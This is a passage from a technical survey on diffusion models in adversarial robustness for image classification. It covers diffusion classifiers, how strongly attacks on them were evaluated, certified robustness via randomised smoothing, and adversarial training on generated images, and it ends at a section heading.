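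A diffusion model has no practical way to compute p(x | y) exactly, but its training objective supplies a lower bound, called the variational bound. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, write it as

log p(x | y) ≥ −D_y + C, where D_y = E[ w_t · ‖ε̂(x_t, t, y) − ε‖² ].

Here ε is the noise that turns x into x_t, and ε̂ is the network's prediction of that noise when it receives the label y. The average runs over noise levels and random draws, w_t weights each noise level, and C is a small constant that they ignore. Using the bound in place of the likelihood gives

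p(y | x) ≈ exp(−D_y) / Σ_k exp(−D_k),

so the most probable label is the one with the lowest average denoising error.

The formula is exact if the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood is the same for every class, because a common factor then cancels. An attacker therefore benefits from images for which the gap is larger for the correct class than for a wrong one.

### Two classes and three noise draws

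Suppose an image consists of a single brightness value x. In the class "light", x follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. In the class "dark", the mean is −1 and the standard deviation is also 1. The image to classify has x = 0.5.

At a single noise level with α_t = 0.64, the noised input is x_t = 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.6 · ε. For these distributions, the best possible noise prediction is 0.6 · (x_t − 0.8) for "light" and 0.6 · (x_t + 0.8) for "dark".

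| Noise ε | Noisy image x_t | Prediction for "light" | Squared error | Prediction for "dark" | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.30 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 0.06 |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.42 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 1.85 |

The average error is 0.54 for "light" and 1.00 for "dark", so the classifier picks "light". The first draw alone would have given the wrong answer, which is why the method averages over many draws or noise levels. The formula gives "light" a probability of 61% rather than the true 73% because the example uses one noise level and omits the weights.

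With enough draws, an attacker can change the answer only by pushing x below 0, where "dark" really is the more probable class. A generative classifier is appealing because, if the model is accurate, its mistakes lie where the image itself is ambiguous.

### Perfect and real diffusion models

Chen and colleagues worked out how a diffusion model would classify images if it had the lowest possible denoising error on both the training and test images. This optimal model compares the input with the real images of each class and chooses the class whose images are closest. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 100% under AutoAttack.

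That result is weak evidence about real models, because the optimal model has memorised the test images and their labels. An attacked image stays close to its original, which is among the images the classifier compares it with.

The trained diffusion classifier had 93.55% clean accuracy but only 35.94% under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Earlier generative classifiers did worse in the same comparison. A score-based one fell to 0%, and JEM, an energy-based model, fell to 8.20%. Classifying through p(x | y) evidently does not make a model robust by itself.

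The 35.94% figure is probably reliable, because this classifier is much easier to attack than a purifier. The network handles each noise level separately, so the gradient passes through one network call instead of a chain of 100. Gradients from repeated runs are also almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 98%.

On attacked images, the trained model's denoising error was much larger than the optimal model's. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model estimates probabilities badly for such images, or that the variational bound is loose for them. RDC is designed to move an image out of the regions where this happens before classifying it.

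### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

RDC begins with a step called likelihood maximisation. Since the true label is unknown, this step uses the diffusion model without a label and looks for a nearby image x̂ with a lower denoising error:

minimise over x̂: E[ w_t · ‖ε̂(x̂_t, t) − ε‖² ], subject to ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

The complete procedure is as follows:

1. Add noise to the current image at one randomly chosen level.
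2. Compute the gradient of the denoising error with respect to the image, and move the image so that the error falls.
3. Bring any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the input back within that limit.
4. Repeat these steps until there have been five updates.
5. Compute the denoising error for every class and choose the class with the lowest.

The limit in step 3 stops the image from drifting into another class. Likelihood maximisation is a form of purification, and a defender can also place it in front of an ordinary classifier.

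A standard diffusion model needs a separate pass for every class at every noise level. With 10 classes and a typical 1,000 noise levels, that makes 10,000 passes per image. Chen and colleagues changed the network's last layer to predict the noise for all classes at once, which reduces the total to 1,000 passes.

With the usual denoising objective, this network reached only about 60% accuracy because its predictions for different classes were nearly identical. Training it with an ordinary classification loss raised test accuracy to 82.48%, but robust accuracy was 0% and the network could no longer generate images. Chen and colleagues finally trained it to copy the predictions of a standard label-conditioned model. Since the network trained with the classification loss had the same architecture, its failure suggests that any robustness the classifier has comes from learning to denoise.

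The table gives their main CIFAR-10 results, with times on an RTX 3090 graphics card. The adversarially trained networks learned from both real and diffusion-generated images.

| Defence | Seconds per image | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Spatial distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training against ℓ∞ | 0.01 | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Adversarial training against ℓ2 | 0.01 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
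| DiffPure, t* = 0.1 | 0.60 | 90.97% | 44.53% | 72.65% | 12.89% |
| Likelihood maximisation, ordinary classifier | 0.10 | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 9.76 | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| RDC | 1.43 | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

These times can be compared only with one another, because DiffPure took far longer in other researchers' tests. RDC uses about ten times as many passes as DiffPure but takes only 2.4 times as long, probably because the passes for different noise levels can run in parallel. A version of RDC that handles each class separately takes 9.86 seconds and keeps 80.07% accuracy against the ℓ∞ attack, so the faster network is more than four points less accurate under that attack. *ADBM* (2024) introduces a purifier that can work with a single denoising step, and puts RDC's computation at several hundred times that purifier's.

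### How strong were the attacks on RDC?

Chen and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 512 test images. To get exact gradients, an attacker has to differentiate through likelihood maximisation, whose updates are themselves gradients. This requires second derivatives and a lot of memory, so the main test used BPDA, which skips that stage in the backward pass. But likelihood maximisation is also the stage that raises accuracy from 35.94% to 75.67%, so the 75.67% figure depends on how well BPDA works against it.

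Three results suggest that BPDA is good enough for attacking RDC. With one update instead of five, exact gradients fit into memory, and the attack using them left accuracy at 69.53%, compared with 69.92% for BPDA, a difference of two images. On 64 images, averaging gradients over five or ten runs left RDC's accuracy at 68.75%, the same as with one run. RDC's gradients also varied far less from run to run than DiffPure's. However, a steady gradient can point in the wrong direction, and the comparison with exact gradients covers only one update.

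Two further attacks were less effective than BPDA. One searched for images that were both misclassified and already probable under the diffusion model, so that likelihood maximisation would leave them alone. It was run with three weights on the second aim and counted as a success if any of them worked, yet RDC kept 77.54% accuracy. One of the weights was zero, which leaves only the classification loss, so the attack should have done about as well as BPDA. The gap of nearly two points may be due to random variation or a less thorough search. The other attack imitated the class scores of an image from a different class. It clearly did not work, since RDC's accuracy under it was 90.04%, slightly above its clean accuracy.

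In their DiffHammer study, Wang and colleagues re-tested likelihood maximisation in front of an ordinary classifier. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual size, the defence kept 69.57% accuracy under BPDA but 40.55% under PGD with EOT, so BPDA overestimated its robustness by 29 points. Under worst-of-10 scoring, accuracy against PGD with EOT fell to 20.90%. Chen and colleagues had reported 71.68% for the same defence at twice the budget.

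The re-test does not show that RDC fails in the same way. The diffusion classifier retains some robustness of its own, while an ordinary classifier has almost none, and the exact-gradient result with one update still supports RDC. The obvious next experiment is to attack all five updates with exact gradients and checkpointing, as Kassis and colleagues did with MimicDiffusion.

The compute required should not rule out such a test. Each run of RDC takes about 1,000 passes, so a 100-step attack without averaging would need about 100,000. The attacks on DiffPure that averaged 20 runs per step needed twice as many.

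Even if RDC's reported results are correct, its lead has shrunk. It beat the best adversarially trained network in the 2023 comparison by 4.77 points, or about 24 images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model now on RobustBench comes within half a point of RDC's accuracy under attack, and its clean accuracy is nearly four points higher.

### Attacks not seen in training

RDC never trains on attacked images, so nothing in its training favours one norm. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results support this. RDC beats the network trained against ℓ∞ by 12 points on ℓ2 attacks, and the network trained against ℓ2 by 22 points on ℓ∞ attacks. On ℓ2 attacks, however, the network trained against them is almost three points better than RDC.

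Chen and colleagues claim an average advantage of more than 30 points, but most of it comes from spatial distortion. Without that attack, RDC averages 78.85% over the two norms, compared with 70.32% for the network trained against ℓ∞. Spatial distortion did not lower the plain diffusion classifier's accuracy at all, although small pixel changes lowered it by 58 points, so the attack may not have worked. Spatial distortion had also seemed to do limited damage to DiffPure until Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients.

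Results on other datasets come from small samples. On 128 images from CIFAR-100, RDC kept 53.12% accuracy at 8/255, while the best adversarially trained network kept 42.67% and DiffPure only 7.81%. On 256 images from a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, RDC kept 58.40% accuracy at 4/255, classifying four or five more images correctly than adversarial training did.

A generative classifier can also use adversarial training. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) applies it to energy-based models like JEM and reports 68.76% robust and 90.39% clean accuracy. The model also passed basic checks for gradient masking. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) trains Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on images altered by PGD, but its white-box tests use only PGD and the fast gradient sign method. Both methods require choosing an attack in advance, which generative classifiers can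 otherwise avoid.

### Shortcut features

Some of the interest in generative classifiers comes from a different kind of robustness. A discriminative classifier may learn a shortcut, a feature that usually accompanies the right label in the training data but has no necessary connection with it. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, very few blond people are men, so a network trained to recognise blond hair may rely partly on signs of gender and make more mistakes on blond men.

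*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) argues that generative training reduces this problem. Once a shortcut gives the right label for most training images, a discriminative classifier has little left to learn from them, but a generative model still has to account for the whole image, including the features that define the class.

They trained diffusion models for four image benchmarks and a language model for one text benchmark, all from scratch. In each case they measured accuracy on the group or setting where shortcuts fail:

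| Benchmark | Best discriminative method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on unusual backgrounds) | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 (cell images from a new hospital) | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images from later years) | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on all five datasets, though by only half a point on CelebA. But on ordinary test data, it was less accurate than a classifier with standard training for CelebA, and much less accurate for CivilComments, at 79.8% against 90.6%.

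These tests do not measure resistance to an attacker. A new hospital changes the images in ways unrelated to the classifier's weaknesses, whereas an attacker searches for those weaknesses. A model can learn the right features and still assign the wrong probability to a carefully altered image. Li and colleagues also cite earlier findings that adversarial robustness does not carry over to shifts such as a change of hospital.

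### A faster generative classifier

Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, replaced the diffusion model with a visual autoregressive (VAR) model. A VAR model converts an image into tokens, entries from a fixed list of visual patterns, and predicts them from a coarse version of the image to a fine one. The likelihood is the product of the predicted probabilities:

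p(x | y) = Π_k p(r_k | r_1, …, r_{k−1}, y),

where r_k is the set of tokens at scale k. One pass per class gives this product for the tokenised image, with no need to average over noise.

The basic version reached 83.30% accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The improved version, A-VARC+, uses the first six scales to narrow the classes to ten, then the full likelihood to narrow them to three. It chooses among those three by averaging the likelihood over three slightly noisy copies. Additional training strengthens the label's influence.

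| Classifier on ImageNet-100 | Accuracy | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.90% | 4.1 |
| Diffusion classifier, two stages | 90.30% | 415,056 |
| Basic VAR classifier | 83.30% | 14,105 |
| A-VARC+ | 89.32% | 4,649 |

A-VARC+ needs 89 times less computation than the diffusion classifier but still over 1,100 times as much as a ResNet-50.

A-VARC+ is faster than the diffusion classifier but less robust to changes in the data. On sketches of ImageNet objects, it scored 34.0%, compared with 53.7% for the diffusion classifier and 45.5% for ResNet-50. Chen, Inouye and Gao conclude that the diffusion classifier's advantage on sketches probably comes from training on noisy images rather than from generative classification itself.

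Their main experiments do not include adversarial attacks. However, adding a small amount of noise to an image's internal features changed 69% of its tokens, although the reconstructed picture looked almost the same. An attacker might exploit this instability. A test that relied on ordinary gradients could miss the problem, because converting an image into tokens is non-differentiable.

### A small classifier on frozen features

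Using a diffusion model only to extract features takes much less computation. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) add a fixed amount of random noise to an image and run it through a diffusion network trained without labels. They feed the values from one of the network's middle layers to a small classifier, the only part they train. Classifying an image takes at most one pass through the diffusion network plus a small final calculation, and training requires no attacked images.

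With small classifiers that use an attention layer, they reported CIFAR-10 accuracies of 46% to 56% under AutoAttack. These results may be unreliable, because the most robust version scored 56% under AutoAttack but 44.38% under APGD, a version of PGD that AutoAttack already includes. AutoAttack should lower accuracy at least as much as APGD does. The random noise is a likely cause of the discrepancy, as in Lee and Kim's tests of AutoAttack on DiffPure. Simpler linear classifiers on the same kind of features kept only 4% or 5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

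Huang and colleagues re-tested an attention version with a reported accuracy of 46.0% and reduced it to 17.3% with a simple attack using EOT. They also trained a linear classifier on features from another diffusion model, fixing the noise so that randomness could not distort the test. This classifier resisted very small changes better than a normally trained network, but it was not competitive with adversarial training. Huang and colleagues therefore use diffusion features to guide adversarial training instead of relying on them as a defence.

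## Can diffusion models give provable robustness?

Diffusion models can help to prove that a classifier resists small ℓ2 changes to an image. The proof uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. In most versions, the diffusion model cleans each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. When the diffusion model is itself the classifier, the proven accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 70.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. DiffPure has about the same accuracy when tested against attacks of that size, but a better attack could lower its accuracy without affecting the proven figure. However, the guarantees cover only a small part of the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the most accurate ones need a very large amount of computation.

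### How randomised smoothing works

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + noise) = c ).

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. Let p be the probability of the winning class. If p is above one half, g gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

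R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies. An attacker who changes the image by δ moves the whole cloud by δ, and if δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Cohen and colleagues asked which f would lose the most votes from such a move. It turns out to be one with a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, for which the winning class keeps a probability of

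Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

In the example, a change of length 0.3 can lower the probability from 0.9 to no less than 0.75. A change of length 0.64 can lower it to 0.5, where the majority class may change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the class probabilities alone.

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. A higher noise level σ allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise, so raising it trades accuracy for robustness.

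### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 new ones to count how often f returns it. They then replace p with a lower confidence bound, which has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. The table shows the effect of the sample size for σ = 0.5.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p if 90% agree | Radius if 90% agree | Radius if all agree |
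|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 | 1.91 |

The last column is a hard limit because even if all n copies get the same label, they only show that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). The largest provable radius therefore grows very slowly with n.

Predicting a label without a radius takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. The prediction procedure abstains if the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can use a change slightly shorter than R to bring the vote close to a tie and force the system to abstain, although such a change can't make g choose another class.

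### Adding a diffusion model

An ordinary classifier is not trained on heavily noisy images and labels them badly, which makes p small. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images. Denoised smoothing, a method from 2020, instead places a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced that denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model.

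The two methods describe noise differently. Smoothing adds noise to an unscaled image, while a diffusion model expects √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise. Multiplying the smoothed image by √α_t gives its noise a variance of α_t σ², which has to equal 1 − α_t. The procedure for each copy is therefore:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the time t at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ².
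3. Multiply the noisy image by √α_t.
4. Call the diffusion model once and compute its one-step estimate of the clean image.
5. Classify that estimate and record the label as one vote.

These diffusion models scale pixel values from −1 to 1, while certificates use a scale from 0 to 1, so a certificate's σ must be doubled to match the model's scale. A σ of 0.5 becomes 1.0, which gives α_t = 0.5. This is about three times as much noise as DiffPure adds on CIFAR-10.

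The proof needs no assumption about the denoiser because Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any function f, deterministic or random, and the denoiser and classifier together form one such function. If the diffusion model generates a wrong object, or an attacker finds an input on which it fails badly, votes go to other classes and the radius shrinks or disappears. The radius holds even for the worst f consistent with the vote. Its calculation does not use gradients, so masked gradients cannot inflate it.

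### The results of 2022

Carlini and colleagues certified 1,000 ImageNet images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table compares their certified accuracy with the best earlier result at each radius and with denoised smoothing from 2020.

| ℓ2 radius on ImageNet | Diffusion model | Best earlier method | Denoised smoothing (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 57.0% | 33.0% |
| 1.0 | 54.3% | 44.6% | 14.0% |
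| 1.5 | 38.1% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| 2.0 | 29.5% | 30.4% | – |
| 3.0 | 13.1% | 23.4% | – |

Carlini and colleagues claimed that their method led at radii up to 2, but in these figures an earlier method is slightly ahead from 1.5 onwards. Each row also uses the best of three noise levels, so no single classifier achieves every result in the column.

On CIFAR-10, the method reached 63.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, close to the previous best of 63.4%. Part of that result comes from the classifier, a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger image collection. With a WideResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 55.7%. Training that network further on denoised images raised it to 63.8%, so the extra data was not needed to match the earlier result.

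### Why one denoising step can beat many

Running the full reverse process produces sharper images than a one-step estimate, but standard classifiers recognise them less well. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the fresh noise that each reverse step adds, which destroys some of the information about the photograph that was available at the first step. The process then fills the gaps with plausible details that may belong to another class. A one-step estimate is blurry but mostly faithful to the original.

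A further experiment supports this explanation. Carlini and colleagues tried a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise. At σ = 0.5, a WideResNet correctly classified 73.0% of the denoised images, compared with 64.0% after one-step denoising. The vision transformer gained only 1.5 points. Many deterministic steps can therefore beat a single step, but this sampler calls the diffusion model 35 times per copy instead of once. These figures measure accuracy on denoised images, not certified robustness.

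Even when it denoises in a single step, a diffusion model benefits from training on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained several models on different ranges of noise and tested them at σ = 0.5. Classification accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only at that level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

DensePure handles the randomness of the multi-step reverse process by running it several times on each noisy copy and taking a vote over the results. The outcome counts as one vote in the smoothing procedure. DensePure reached 64.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, between Carlini and colleagues' results with and without further training of the transformer.

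### Denoised images differ from real ones

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, examined the errors that one-step denoising leaves behind. Substituting the noisy image into the one-step formula gives

denoised image = x + √((1 − α_t)/α_t) · (true noise − predicted noise).

The factor before the bracket equals σ, so the same prediction error has a larger effect at higher noise levels. The classifier has to label images that differ systematically from its training data, a problem known as covariate shift.

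Carlini and colleagues had already trained classifiers on denoised images made with random noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues instead start with random noise, adjust it by gradient ascent so that the denoised image misleads the classifier, and train on the result. One gradient step is usually enough. The certificate remains valid under this training because the theorem holds for any classifier.

On ImageNet, this training gave a certified accuracy of 74% at a radius of 0.5 and 29% at 3.0. Training on random noise gave 68% and 22%, and the classifier without further training reached 62% and 13%. The test used only 100 images, so a difference of six or seven points is six or seven images. The CIFAR-10 test used 500 images and a smaller classifier than Carlini and colleagues' transformer. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 was 23.0% for the unmodified classifier, 42.8% with random noise and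 46.6% with adversarial noise.

In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) combined purification with classifiers already trained for smoothing. A second, local round of smoothing brings the purified copies closer together. They report 53.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, up from 36.0% for their best baseline.

### Guidance with a privacy budget

Guided purifiers such as GDMP pull the image towards the input at every reverse step. This breaks the smoothing proof, which requires f to depend on the input only through one noisy copy. Each further use of the input exposes f to more of the attacker's change.

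Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, measure that exposure with differential privacy, a theory that limits how much a random output can reveal about its input. Several looks at the same image through independent Gaussian noise reveal as much as a single look with noise σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σ_k².

For example, four looks at the photograph with a noise level of 2 count as one look with a noise level of 1. The defence starts from pure noise and guides each step towards the photograph. It counts the guidance at each step towards a fixed total of 1/σ², and stops guiding when it reaches that total. The protection comes from the noise that the reverse process already adds, and the usual radius formula still holds.

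So far the gains are small. The published comparison gives certified accuracy only at radius 0, which is the share of images the system labels correctly without abstaining. On 250 ImageNet images with σ = 2.0, the guided method scored 32.0% with a vote over five runs per copy. DensePure scored 31.2%, a difference of two images, and one-step denoising scored 26.8%. At σ = 1.0, one-step denoising was best, at 62.0%.

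### Noise chosen for each input

A single σ cannot suit every radius. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) re-ran the 2022 method on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.25, its certified accuracy was 57.0% at a radius of 0.5 but zero at 1.0. With σ = 1.0, it was only 32.2% at 0.5 but still 4.9% at 2.0. Their 57.0% is lower than the original 63.0%, perhaps partly because they used a tenth as many noisy copies.

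The best noise level differs from image to image, but an attacker may be able to influence a system that chooses it. Sun and colleagues proved that the smoothing guarantee still holds if the chosen level is constant throughout the certified region. They ensure this with a second smoothed classifier, which picks a noise level of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for each image and has its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their chances of a sampling error add up. SSNI also sets the noise for each image but has no such guarantee.

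After further training of the classifier, the method certified 45.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 and 6.7% at 2.0. A fixed σ of 0.25 is clearly better at the smaller radius, even without that training, but the method covers the whole range with one classifier. It beat an earlier system with the same aim, which certified 39.2% and 5.3% at those radii. A certificate with 10,000 copies took 22.6 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

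### Certificates for diffusion classifiers

The methods so far use a diffusion model to help an ordinary classifier. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) instead certified classifiers that compare a diffusion model's denoising errors between classes. Such a classifier already averages over random noise, which limits how fast its class probabilities can change as the image changes. Dividing the gap between the top two probabilities by this maximum rate gives a certified radius without further smoothing. But the argument assumes that the probabilities change at the maximum rate all the way from the original image to the altered one, so it can never certify a radius above 0.39. The average certified radius was 0.156.

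Larger radii require smoothing, so the diffusion classifier must accept noisy images. Chen and colleagues' best version denoises the noisy image once and uses the result as a reference. It then adds more noise, denoises again under each label, and picks the label whose results stay closest to the reference. Using the same noise for every label makes the comparison much steadier and cuts the computation by a factor of ten on CIFAR-10.

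The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, again with the best noise level at each radius.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method before diffusion models | 74.9% | 63.4% | 52.4% | 39.8% |
| Carlini and colleagues, existing classifier | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Carlini and colleagues, further training | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
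| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

The diffusion classifier clearly leads at small radii, although Chen and colleagues used only 10,000 noisy copies and no extra training data. They tested it on 512 images, so the 70.7% figure has a margin of error of about four points. At a radius of 1.0, adversarial training on denoised images does better.

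Each noisy copy requires many denoising passes for every class. Chen and colleagues report a billion network calls per image for the results in the table, although the quantities they list (10,000 copies, 1,000 noise levels and 10 classes) multiply to 100 million. They report 400 million calls for DensePure. On ImageNet, they reduced the images to 64 by 64 pixels, used 1,000 copies and certified 38.3% of the images at a radius of 0.5.

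### From ℓ2 radii to ℓ∞ budgets

An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so a certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ change only up to about 2.3/255. The gap is larger on ImageNet because the possible ℓ2 length grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, and a 224 by 224 image has 150,528 of them. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 can reach an ℓ2 length of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the ImageNet results above. A radius of 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ change only up to a third of one brightness level.

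To cover every ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a certificate needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. At 1.75, Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of images with adaptive noise and 7.3% with a fixed σ of 1.0. The leading network on RobustBench classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack at 8/255. Smoothed classifiers may well resist more ℓ∞ attacks than these certificates can prove, since an image that can't be certified may still withstand attack. The certificates therefore cannot show whether the Robust Diffusion Classifier's accuracy under attack is really 75.67%, and they apply to a version without its cleaning stage.

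The comparison is much closer at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Chen and colleagues proved an accuracy of 70.7%, and Du and colleagues measured 70.00% for DiffPure with one purification. However, an adversarially trained network kept 84.77% in the tests of the Robust Diffusion Classifier.

### Are the certificates practical?

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis and colleagues object that such certificates are impractical. This is fair for the certified diffusion classifier but less so for one-step denoising, which processed 825 noisy copies per second on CIFAR-10 using an A100 graphics card. At that rate, certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes, and certifying all 10,000 test images at one noise level takes about two weeks. But a developer has to measure certified accuracy only once, before deployment.

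Everyday use can rely on far fewer noisy copies. A vote over 100 would take about 0.12 seconds in large batches, while DiffPure needed 5.29 seconds to purify a single copy on the same type of graphics card. If all 100 agree at σ = 0.5, and a few separate copies have already picked the class, the vote also certifies a radius of 0.75, so if an attacker has changed the original photograph by less than that, the smoothed classifier gives both versions the same label. Large images take longer. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per ImageNet image for denoising and classification, and if that figure is for one noisy copy, 10,000 copies would take over four hours.

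The advantage of certification is that its results last. Better attacks overturned DiffPure's reported accuracy within a year or so, but a certified figure can be wrong only if the proof or code contains a mistake or the sampling is unlucky, and the developer sets the risk of unlucky sampling in advance.

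## Does training on generated images make classifiers more robust?

Adversarial training on generated images makes classifiers more robust, and its results have held up better under attack than those of purifiers. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best network trained without extra data kept 57.14% accuracy in 2020. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues raised this to 66.10% with images from a diffusion model (*Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, 2021), and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached about 74% (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). The finished classifier is an ordinary deterministic network, so AutoAttack can test it properly. However, the protection is strongest against the kind of attack used in training, and there is much less evidence for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10.

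### The recipe

Gowal and colleagues' method has three steps:

1. Train a generative model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the original training set.
2. Draw a large number of images from the generator and label them with the ordinary classifier.
3. Run adversarial training on a mixture of real and generated images.

The last step minimises

α · E_real[ max_δ L(f(x + δ), y) ] + (1 − α) · E_generated[ max_δ L(f(x + δ), ŷ) ],

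where ŷ is the label from the ordinary classifier and α sets the weight of the real images. The trainer attacks generated images in the same way as real ones.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, skipped the labelling by using a diffusion model that generates images of a requested class. They also fixed each epoch at 50,000 images, regardless of how many generated images were available. In their largest runs, 10,000 of these were real and 40,000 were generated. Over 2,000 epochs, the network therefore trained on each real image about 400 times, but on each of the 50 million generated images only once or twice.

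### Why images from the same data can help

The generator learns from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier, so it is not obvious why its images should help. Adding more real photographs clearly helps. The 2020 network reached 65.87% when it was also trained on pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection since withdrawn because it contained offensive images. But many researchers believed generated images were too uniform to be a good substitute.

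Robust classifiers need more training data than ordinary ones. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023) use a simple model that shows why. Two classes have average images μ and −μ, and every pixel value contains random noise with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the results, and picks the class by the sign of the total. It estimates its weights by averaging n training images, after reversing the sign of those in the second class, so each weight has an error of about σ/√n.

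On an ordinary image, these errors partly cancel. An ℓ∞ attacker can push every pixel value by ε in the harmful direction, so the errors add up and the total shifts by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Only a larger n makes the errors small.

This explains why more data helps, but not why generated data does. If a generator in this model estimated μ from the same n images and sampled around its estimate, even ten million samples would reproduce the error in that estimate. A diffusion model can help only if it extracts information from the images that the classifier's own training misses.

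Generated images may also help partly by reducing robust overfitting, a decline in robustness late in training. Wang and colleagues found that their generated images eliminated this decline, but stopping training early can also avoid it. In their comparison, a WRN-34-20 from the work that proposed early stopping keeps 53.42% accuracy under attack, while a smaller WRN-28-10 trained with a million generated images keeps 63.35%. (The two numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth and width.) The training methods differ in other ways too, but a gap of about ten points suggests that generated images do more than prevent the late decline.

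Generated images may also fill the gaps between training images. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to give one answer throughout a small region around each training image, but most test images lie outside these regions. Standard augmentations such as cropping or masking part of a photograph produce images close to the original, so they do little to fill these gaps. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) argues that generated samples are more diverse and "help densify the image manifold", meaning they fill in the set of natural images more completely.

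Gowal and colleagues tested a crude version of this idea by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 training images in each class and drawing 100,000 new images per class. The new images were varied but extremely blurry. Replacing a fifth of each training batch with them raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, but replacing more than half lowered it. Varied images therefore help slightly even when they are unrealistic, though diffusion images help much more.

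### Wrong labels

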